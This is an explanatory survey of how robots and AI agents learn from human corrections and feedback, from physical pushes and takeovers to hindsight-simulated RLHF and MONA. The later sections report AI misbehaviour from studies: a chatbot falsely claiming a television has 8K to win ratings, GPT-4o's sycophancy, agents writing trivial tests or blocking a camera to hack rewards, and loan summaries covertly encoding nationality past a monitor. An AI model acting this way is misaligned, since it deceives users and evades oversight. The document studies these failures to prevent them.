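A person can also push a robot arm. Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance. They give way like a spring and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the push to learn what the person wants, building on work by Bajcsy and colleagues from 2017 and 2018.

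They assume that the person's reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table. The robot knows the features, Φ, but not the correct weights, θ. It plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights, and when someone pushes it, it does the following:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed. This gives an estimate of the path the person would prefer.
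2. It compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The update is

new θ = old θ + α × [Φ(preferred path) − Φ(planned path)]

This rule follows from the assumption that the person considers the preferred path an improvement. Let ΔΦ be the difference in features. The robot chooses the weights θ that maximize θ · ΔΦ, the preferred path's advantage in reward, minus |θ − old θ|²/(2α), a penalty for large changes. At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΔΦ = (θ − old θ)/α, which rearranges to the update.

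Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee. Two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, measure how low the arm carries the cup and how upright the cup stays. The weights are 0 for lowness and 0.5 for uprightness, and α is 0.5. Someone pushes the arm down towards the table and accidentally tilts the cup.

| | Lowness | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Preferred path | 0.6 | 0.8 |
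| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weight | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Under the old weights, the planned path scores 0.45 and the preferred path 0.40. Under the new weights, they score 0.445 and 0.48, so the robot now ranks the preferred path, which carries the cup lower, above the planned one. When it replans, it may find a path that scores even higher, such as one with a lowness of 0.6 and an uprightness of 0.9, which scores 0.525. It will also carry the cup low over a second table, even though nobody has pushed it there.

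The push also reduced the weight on keeping the cup upright, which the person didn't want. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues developed a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the weights would become 0.2 and 0.5. In simulations with a person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body, this rule reduced the average number of steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

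#### What happened when people pushed

In the first of two studies, ten people corrected a robot arm that held a cup at the wrong angle, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They had to push significantly less hard and for significantly less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its plan. They rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 on a seven-point scale and the other robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable.

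In the second study, twelve people taught the arm with either rule. Changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and to more accurate weights when two had been wrong at the start. But when only the table weight had been wrong, the robot learned that weight less accurately than when it updated all the weights.

In both studies, the researchers chose the correct weights and showed participants the path to teach. The results are good evidence that people can communicate a known preference by pushing the robot, but they don't measure how well people judge which path is best. The robot also had only two or three features to consider.

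Losey and colleagues treat every push as independent, although someone may need several connected pushes to show the robot what they want. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to learn from such sequences.

### Changing the scene instead of the robot

Even a careful push can have several explanations. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes having the robot replay the same movement while the person moves objects in extended reality, which includes virtual reality, until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the arm's posture and path length can't have been what was wrong, because neither changed.

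People can also use edits to express preferences that they can't convey by pushing the arm. For example, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between a cup and a laptop on a table, but an edit can. An edit can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

Their method, FERRET, learns new features, whereas Losey and colleagues' robot only learned weights for features it already had. The person provides *traces*, series of states that start where a feature is strong and end where it is weak. A trace might begin with the arm above the laptop and end with the two far apart. A neural network learns to give each state in the trace a lower value than the one before. In one version, the relational model, the network receives the arm's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the arm to the right.

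Ngui and colleagues tested whether the network could learn to avoid a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. When the traces moved the robot, every model learned to avoid the whole area around both objects. When the traces moved only the laptop, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one, but two other models, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area.

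These other models did better in a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They had almost no error when the cup was closed. In that test, however, only the robot moved during the traces, while the scene stayed the same.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it's unclear which edits other people would make, or when they would rather move the robot instead. FERRET also doesn't learn how much a feature matters compared with other factors, such as a longer path. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could show this with edits that make a movement barely acceptable.

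### How each method handles a blind spot

The methods leave different parts of the judgement to the person.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who works out the later consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, treated as a value (continuous Deep TAMER) | How good the person thinks this action is | The person |
| Rating, treated as a reward (GUIDE) | How good the person thinks this action is | The agent, using ratings and task rewards |
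| Takeover (RLIF) | That the robot's behaviour has become unacceptable | The person judges the robot's prospects, and the agent traces the cause |
| Push | Which features of a path should count for more or less | The agent, by planning with the learned weights |
| Scene edit | Which object or property matters | The agent, once it also knows how much the feature matters |

A trainer who never thinks of the dust in the kitchen affects each method differently. In continuous Deep TAMER, the critic learns that turning right earns the most approval, so the actor learns to turn right.

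GUIDE can recover from the trainer's mistake because it also receives the task's reward. Suppose the trainer rates L at −1 and R at +1, but gives +1 for cleaning the kitchen if the robot gets there. With γ = 0.99, going left earns −1 + 0.99 × (10 + 1) = 9.89, while going right earns 1 + 2 = 3. If the trainer's ratings were ten times as large, going left would earn 9.8 and going right 12, so GUIDE would favor the trainer's mistaken choice.

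With RLIF, a trainer who takes over at every left turn teaches the robot to go right. If the trainer instead lets the robot choose and takes over only when it is circling in a clean corner, the robot learns to go left, because the critic propagates the penalty back to the right turn that led there. The robot can therefore learn from someone who notices the problem late, but not from someone who steps in too early for the wrong reason. Scene edits have a similar limit, since people are unlikely to change a part of the scene they haven't thought about.

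A push can spread the mistake furthest. Suppose the robot knows where the dust is, starts and ends each trip at its charger, and uses the dust collected as a feature, with 10 grams counting as 1. If the trainer pushes it from the left-hand trip to the right-hand one, the feature falls from 1 to 0.2. With α = 0.5, the weight on dust falls by 0.4, for example from 0.3 to −0.1. The robot will then avoid dust in every room, including rooms where the trainer's judgement is good. This error is worse than one wrong turn, but the trainer is also much more likely to notice it.

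## What one correction says about nearby actions and later steps

When a person takes over a robot's controls, the simplest way for the robot to learn from the correction is to copy what the person does, as in HG-DAgger. But people control a joystick imprecisely, and several slightly different movements may work equally well. Copying also ignores the action the robot was about to take, which the person has just rejected.

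A policy that outputs one action per state partly makes up for imprecise labels because it roughly averages them. More flexible policies can fit each label separately. An *energy-based model*, for example, scores every possible action and selects actions with low scores. If it is trained to imitate imprecise labels, it can learn a separate low point at each one, and the training raises the scores of good actions right next to them.

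### From a label to a range

Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections (CLIC), Li and colleagues' method for keeping old corrections valid, uses both the robot's rejected action and the person's corrected one. In its basic form, CLIC treats an action as acceptable if it is closer to the person's action than to the robot's. Each new correction narrows the range of acceptable actions.

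Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should drive at 0.6, and the person takes over three times without ever hitting that speed:

| Robot's speed | Person's speed | Range from this correction | Range left after all corrections so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.45 | above 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | below 0.675 | 0.45 to 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | above 0.575 | 0.575 to 0.675 |

The final range contains the right speed, although none of the three labels was right.

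CLIC scores each action from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a correction, rather than storing these ranges. It multiplies the score by the action's current probability and trains the policy towards the result. After the first correction in the table, the formula used in the experiments scores a speed of 0.6 at 0.95 and a speed of 0.4 at 0.27. If the robot had an 80% probability of choosing 0.4 and a 20% probability of choosing 0.6, the new target probability for 0.6 is 47%. Training on the same correction again raises the target to 76%.

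The same idea works when the person gives only a direction. In the earlier corrective COACH example, "more" at speeds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 produced labels whose average was too slow. CLIC treats the same four signals as "above 0.25", "above 0.35", "above 0.45" and "above 0.55". All four are true at 0.6, so the old signals no longer slow the robot down.

When a robot has several motors, half of all possible actions may be closer to the person's action than to the robot's, so CLIC narrows the set to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. When the person has shown a complete action, CLIC can use a ball around that action instead.

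Li and colleagues prove that the sets for a state shrink until only optimal actions remain, under three conditions. The policy must keep trying actions from the remaining set, the trainer must have some chance of correcting every bad action, and each set must contain at least one optimal action. The last condition allows imprecise corrections but not blind spots. If a trainer who never thinks of the kitchen steers the robot right whenever it turns left, every set excludes the left turn, even if turning left is the only optimal action.

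### How much imprecision the sets can absorb

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a nut onto a peg, moving a can, and lifting an object with two arms. A program that could do each task corrected the robot over 160 attempts. They compared CLIC with a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and with simpler policies that output one action. The table shows average success rates.

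| Corrections | CLIC with cones | Diffusion policy, copying labels | Simpler policy, copying labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 95% | 96% | 78% (HG-DAgger) |
| Actions with random errors | 91% | 34% | 17% (HG-DAgger) |
| Directions only | 93% | 2% | 39% (D-COACH) |

Copying worked as well as CLIC when the labels were accurate and the policy was flexible enough. When the labels contained random errors, CLIC worked far better. The researchers made these errors proportional to the distance between the robot's action and the right one, so the errors shrank as the robot improved. A trainer whose errors stayed the same size would be a harder test, because even a small error can make a correction point the wrong way when the robot is nearly right.

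The shape of the set has to match the kind of correction. Balls did slightly better than cones when the actions were accurate, but they never succeeded when the corrections gave only directions. A ball around the old label of 0.3 excludes the right speed of 0.6. Cones can also be too narrow. When every correction pointed 45° away from the right direction, success fell once the cone's opening angle dropped below 90°.

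A correction may also apply to only part of an action. In one test, the program corrected one arm at a time while the other arm continued with its own, possibly wrong, movement. The diffusion policy copied both movements and succeeded 90% of the time. CLIC with cones succeeded 99% of the time because its set allows the uncorrected arm's movement to change.

A person then taught a real KUKA arm to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. From ten difficult starting positions, CLIC succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a diffusion policy and 10% for an energy-based model that copied the same corrections. In another task, the arm learned from directional corrections how to catch a ball, because the movement was too fast to demonstrate. By the end, it caught 40% of the balls on the first attempt and the rest on the second.

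### Sixteen actions at once

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, which makes their movements more coherent. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended CLIC to chunks of sixteen actions, or 1.6 seconds at ten actions per second.

While the person is in control, the SDP method keeps computing the actions the policy would have taken. It then defines a ball of accepted actions around each of the person's sixteen actions. The ball's radius is a fixed fraction, r, of the distance between the person's action and the robot's at that step. If the person drives at 0.7 and the robot would have driven at 0.2, r = 0.1 accepts speeds from 0.65 to 0.75, and r = 0.6 accepts speeds from 0.4 to 1. Only the wider range contains the right speed of 0.6.

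To train the policy, SDP has it generate its own chunk of actions. Whenever an action leaves its ball during generation, SDP replaces it with the person's action for that step. The finished chunk becomes the label, so SDP still uses supervised learning, but the policy can keep its own actions as long as they stay close enough to the person's.

The simulated tasks were much the same as CLIC's, with a program again acting as the trainer:

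| Corrections | SDP | Diffusion policy, copying labels | CLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91.8% | 87.8% | 77.2% |
| With random errors | 86.5% | 71.1% | 60.6% |

Copying worked much better here than in the CLIC experiments, possibly because the policies planned in chunks and the researchers limited the size of the errors. SDP also had an advantage, because the researchers had added the errors themselves and matched the size of the balls to them, using r = 0.1 for accurate corrections and r = 0.6 for noisy ones. Performance changed little over a wide range of r, but a designer would still need a rough idea of how precise the trainer is.

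On the real block-insertion task, the team trained SDP and an ordinary diffusion policy on the same 50 demonstrations and 40 episodes with corrections. Neither could solve the difficult starting positions from the demonstrations alone. After training with the corrections, SDP succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and the ordinary diffusion policy in 23. The person had been correcting SDP's mistakes, which may have made the data more useful to SDP.

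Most of a robot's actions receive no correction. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) use later versions of the policy to label these steps, and keep a label only if the versions agree. Each label again stands for a set, this time with r = 1. On a real tomato-picking task, this method had a success rate of 80%, compared with 40% for SDP with the same human feedback. They warn that several versions can share an error, as nine trainers with the same blind spot would.

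### Correcting states the robot hasn't reached

A good driving instructor takes the wheel well before a crash. A car that copies the instructor then learns what to do in safe situations but gets no labels for dangerous ones. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by applying each correction to states that the car would probably have reached next. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

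1. It predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action, and shows the path on the screen.
2. The person takes over if the path looks unsafe or otherwise wrong.
3. At each step under the person's control, PPL predicts where the car's own choice would have led. For the current state and the next L predicted states, it records that the person's action is better than the car's.

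PPL copies the person's actions in the states where they gave them. For each recorded comparison, it also adds the loss

−log σ(β log π(a⁺) − β log π(a⁻))

where π(a⁺) and π(a⁻) are the policy's probabilities for the person's action and the car's, β is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the car's.

The number of predicted states, L, involves a trade-off. If a car is heading for a parked van, steering left is probably still right 0.2 seconds later. A full second later, the car may need to turn much harder or brake. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a small enough β, the car's shortfall from the person's own performance is at most proportional to

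√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how imperfectly the policy has learned the comparisons. The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the car visits, and δ_pref measures how much the recorded actions differ from what the person and the car would choose in those states. Increasing L reduces δ_dist but raises δ_pref. If ε is 0, raising δ_pref from 0.01 to 0.04 increases the square root from 0.1 to 0.2, so even rare errors can have a large effect. The bound compares the car with the person, so the person's own blind spots don't count as errors.

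Five students with driving licences trained simulated cars. After 10,000 steps, of which the person drove about 2,900, PPL's cars completed 76% of test drives. The next best method reached 46%, and the human drivers 95%. Cai and colleagues then used a trained driving program as the expert to test which part of PPL mattered:

| How the car used a correction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copied it only where the expert gave it | 42% |
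| Copied it in predicted states too | 36% |
| Copied it where given, and preferred it to its own action in predicted states | 81% |

This is strong evidence against treating a correction as an exact label even a fraction of a second later. The same correction was very useful as a comparison, since steering left can be better than driving straight without being exactly right. Success was highest with a horizon of L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and declined with longer horizons.

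PPL also requires less foresight from the person, because the screen shows a prediction of the next second. Replacing the simulator's prediction with a simple one, in which all other traffic stands still, lowered success only from 81% to 78%. But a one-second preview would not show the vacuum cleaner's trainer that a left turn leads to a dusty kitchen. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best corrective action.

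### When the person began to notice

PPL assumes that people step in because they expect trouble within the next second, but they may instead have been growing dissatisfied for some time. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) compared two accounts of what happens before a correction. They used 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm as it moved objects.

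In the first account, the person thinks the robot's behaviour gets worse at every step until they intervene. In the second, they think it improves up to some peak and then gets worse. The data don't show where the peak is, so the program estimates it while learning how the person values each state. Both accounts turn a single correction into many comparisons between neighbouring moments.

The two accounts differ when a robot vacuum cleans a room well for twenty seconds, then turns into an empty corner and circles there until someone stops it. Under the first account, each second of good cleaning ranks below the one before. Under the second, the ranking can rise until the robot turns into the corner, so the good cleaning counts as progress.

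Wang and Fitzgerald also compared the person's correction with the robot's planned path, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. They then tested whether the learned values could be used to identify where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how long it would be until the person intervened.

Comparing the two paths point by point worked especially well for identifying the goal. The steady-decline account predicted the intervention best. In the tests used to choose settings, its average error was 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the peak account and 1.18 for the point-by-point comparison. Combining steady decline with point-by-point comparison worked well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

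This doesn't establish that people's opinion of a robot falls steadily. A value trained to fall at every step also tracks elapsed time, which helps the program predict when something will happen. The predictions also covered only attempts in which someone intervened, so the program never had to recognise an attempt that needed no correction. Shuffling the order of the values made the predictions worse in five of six models, so the order carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to train a robot, so it is unclear which account would lead to better behaviour.

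### Using corrections to decide where to practise

A robot can also learn from the timing and direction of a correction without copying it. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) did this with Miroki, a humanoid robot that had to stack trays, put a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups. Miroki already had a policy for each task but often failed at the final, precise movement.

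A person supervised eight to ten attempts per task and nudged the arm when necessary. The method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), left the existing policy unchanged and learned small adjustments to it in three stages:

- It trained a switch to recognise states up to five steps before a correction, so that the robot adjusts its movements only where a person would soon have stepped in.
- It found the two or three combinations of joint movements that accounted for at least 96% of the total squared size of the corrections. The arm has seven joints.
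- It let the robot practise alone, trying these combinations in both directions, and used the task's reward to learn which adjustments worked.

The switch depends on the assumption that trouble is already visible just before the person acts. When the researchers instead trained a switch on states during corrections, which already showed the effects of the person's help, it never turned on in ten attempts without a person. The switch trained on earlier states turned on in all ten, although for the marker task it caught only 17 of 36 corrections in data it hadn't trained on.

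Each method had twelve attempts per task:

| Task | Existing policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, about the same as the existing policy's 12, while ARC succeeded in 27. With only twelve attempts per task, the difference between five and seven on the marker task could easily be chance. ARC also had the task's reward and extra practice, and it searched fewer combinations of joint movements.

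To make the comparison fairer, Singh and colleagues trained another copying policy that could use only ARC's combinations. In the same states, its median adjustment was 0.52°, compared with 0.14° for ARC. Where the adjustments were large enough to compare, the two policies moved in the same direction along the main combination only 38% of the time. They don't report how often this second copying policy succeeded, so the experiment shows that reward led to different adjustments but not how much the difference helped.

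ARC can recover from a trainer who corrects in the wrong direction, because it tries both directions and keeps the one that earns more reward. If the trainer in the hallway corrects left turns to right turns, the robot will still practise turning left. But if the trainer sees nothing wrong and never intervenes there, the switch stays off and the robot never practises the turn.

### Where plain copying held up

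Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, found much better results for copied corrections. They compared four methods on two simulated tasks, in which a robot picked up strawberries or opened a fridge and picked up a radio. A person decided when to take over, and a planning program produced the corrective movement. Each method ran for four rounds of 25 attempts, with retraining after every round.

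| What the robot learned from | Fridge and radio | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations and corrected actions (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| All actions, including its own uncorrected ones | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| All actions, with more weight on corrections (SIRIUS) | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Corrections as adjustments to an unchanged policy | 19.6% | 46.8% |

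Using corrected actions as ordinary labels gave the best final result on both tasks. Treating the robot's uncorrected actions as labels was far less reliable, probably because the person had let some poor actions pass. Correcting the latest version of the policy in four rounds of 25 attempts gave better results than correcting the original policy for 100 attempts, by 10 percentage points on the fridge task and 3.6 on the strawberry task.

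On six tasks with real robots, including making popcorn and preparing breakfast, people provided the corrections. Policies trained on the corrected actions succeeded in at least 23 of 25 attempts on each task. Across all eight tasks, 100 attempts with corrections raised average success from 25.6% to 93.9%, while 100 additional demonstrations raised it to 58.3%.

These results support treating a correction as a label for the state in which the person gave it, at least when the correction is good. They don't show how well copying works when corrections are imprecise, because the simulated movements came from a planner and the real-world experiments compared corrections only with extra demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also didn't include CLIC, SDP or PPL.

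The I3L results also suggest that copying may have failed on Miroki partly because the copying policy learned adjustments to an unchanged policy, rather than because it used corrections as labels. On Miroki, it learned these adjustments from only eight to ten attempts. In the I3L experiments, learning such adjustments left the robot worse than before on both tasks, even with 100 attempts, while retraining the whole policy on the corrected actions worked well.

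## Feedback given before and after the consequences are known

Most experiments with robots and games can't show how far ahead the trainer was looking, because the trainer judged each action only once. A more direct test has people judge the same behaviour before and after they learn its consequences. Researchers have done this with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the answer before the television arrives. The rating therefore depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, which they judge largely from what the chatbot said.

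*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lack of foresight can become a much more serious problem when the AI's output influences the trainer's mistake. A trainer who overlooks the dusty kitchen does so whatever the robot does, but a shopper's mistake depends on the chatbot's answer. Training for higher ratings can therefore produce answers that cause the mistake.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest model has a 20% chance of having it. The television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that the resolution is unknown, the customer buys nothing. If it says that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure that it does and buys it.

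| Chatbot's answer | Value the customer expects | Average value once the television arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "Resolution unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Immediate ratings favour the false answer, and ratings after delivery favour the honest one.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

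1. The chatbot advises a real or simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A *world model*, which can be another language model, simulates the outcome.
4. An evaluator judges the advice with the outcome in view, and the chatbot trains on that judgement.

Both kinds of judgement average the customer's benefit, U, over possible states of the world, s:

foresight value = average of U, with s drawn from b(s | conversation)

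hindsight value = average of U, with s drawn from P(s)

Here b is what the customer believes after the conversation, and P is the world model's prediction, which doesn't take the conversation as input. The conversation still affects the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, but it no longer changes the predicted quality of the purchase.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each, the chatbot had a table of three options with their prices and eight features, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest option with the required feature divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for a television when a $1,438 one had the required feature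 scored 0.77.

During training, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and evaluators and served as the world model. It compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. The table shows results for a smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping task. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

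| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, feedback after the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, feedback after the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training but the true benefit fell. In one conversation, this chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table didn't give that model's resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 model, which did have 8K.

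### What 200 shoppers thought later

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B that had been trained on one kind of feedback or the other. Each person had a requirement, asked the chatbot for information and decided whether to buy. They immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again on the same scale. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

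| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one was far more useful. This is strong evidence against the foresight assumption in this setting. Shoppers knew what they wanted but couldn't check the facts their judgement depended on.

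How well people foresaw the consequences also depended on which chatbot advised them. Their immediate ratings correlated with the true benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). A designer who tests evaluators on honest advice may therefore overestimate how well they will judge a chatbot trained on their approval.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, and its participants tested the chatbots rather than trained them. In a separate check, the simulated evaluator's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This agreement is a good reason to use the evaluator for this task, but choosing a product with one required feature is much simpler than a decision such as choosing a career.

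### When a simulated outcome is good enough

A simulation doesn't have to be perfect to replace the evaluator's foresight. In the television example, if a world model put the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 20%, the purchase would have an estimated average value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the honest answer would still score higher. At 60%, the estimate would be 0.2, and training would favour the false answer.

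Liang and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot can't directly influence the world model's forecast, because the simulation doesn't use the conversation. But the chatbot can still learn to steer customers towards products that the world model consistently overrates. When they used the chatbot's own, less accurate model to simulate outcomes, the true benefit under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

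The simulation also has to continue long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in benefit between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 10, the limit is about 11 after 20 steps and 1.3 after 40. For the robot vacuum cleaner in the hallway, one more step would reveal the dust in the kitchen, but the important consequences of medical or financial advice may be years away.

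Seeing only a little of what follows an action can make a judgement of it worse. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had AI judges score 2,849 actions by language-model agents, first from the earlier events alone and then with increasing amounts of what came later. In one household task, an agent put a mug in a cabinet too early, took it out, heated it in a microwave and put it back. One judge's score for the premature placement rose to 0.90 when its input included the immediate result of each action, while its score for opening the microwave fell to 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the input extended to the heating, and to 0.76 when it covered the whole attempt.

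*RELACE* (2026) uses a similar comparison to assign credit. It computes how likely the agent's own model was to produce an action given the information available at the time, then computes this again with the final outcome added. The action stays the same, so the change in likelihood comes from the added outcome. The method doesn't require anyone to foresee the outcome or simulate other actions.

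A simulated outcome can also omit the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the $950 and $770 models both had them. A chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and got working racks, so the evaluator saw a good outcome but not the cheaper alternative. The true score was 770/950 = 0.81. Liang and colleagues call this version *partial hindsight* and also tested an *oracle* version that reveals everything. An evaluator in the hallway example would have the same difficulty if they saw the 2 grams on the right but never saw what was on the left.

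### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update relied partly on quick ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including changes to memory, the use of fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified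 the sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This fits the argument for hindsight feedback, since people usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they have acted on an answer. But it is an early assessment by the developer, which published no test of the update without the thumb ratings. Some users may also have liked the flattery for its own sake, without misjudging its consequences. Measuring long-term satisfaction would correct their ratings only if they later regretted the flattery or tired of it.

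The checks before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new model, and their thumb ratings, comparisons and usage looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Users who rate an answer immediately can miss the same problems as the users whose ratings trained the model, so their approval was weak evidence that the update was good.

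### Relying on foresight deliberately

Unlike RLHS, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) keeps actual outcomes out of the overseer's judgement, because a powerful agent may learn to produce outcomes that only look good. Earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer didn't want is called *reward hacking*. MONA targets hacks that need several steps, such as interfering with a sensor now to collect a false reward later.

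At each step, a MONA agent maximises only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a). The approval mustn't depend on what actually happened next. The agent can still carry out long plans, but each step has to look useful to the overseer at the time. If a step only makes sense as part of a plan that the overseer doesn't understand, training gives the agent no reason to take it.

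Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving ordinary reinforcement learning the same step-by-step feedback as MONA. In the first, a Gemini language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

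Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the reward the program later earned, so it rewarded easy tests. For a sorting problem, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back.

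The second setting used invented loan applications. The agent wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. The researchers made the correct decision match the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality always. Each decision earned +1 if correct and −1 if not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

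The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, even though a monitor hardly ever found nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

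The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is the grid world in which Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the overseer's approval. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects the box. The agent can block the camera first, then push in two boxes for twice the reward. In the reference results that *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* analysed, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained using MONA with ideal approval never blocked the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

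### When hindsight brings the problem back

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, a fixed copy of a language model read each summary and made the decision, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent was still maximising only one step's reward, but it again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The fixed model responded to the tone, so biased summaries received higher approval.

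Farquhar and colleagues warn that methods like RLHS can reinforce wrong behaviour by showing overseers its results. Liang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the two projects deal with different mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' example, the chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K, so revealing the fact corrects the customer. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, the measure of success rewarded the use of nationality, so showing the overseer a higher score reinforced the wrong behaviour.

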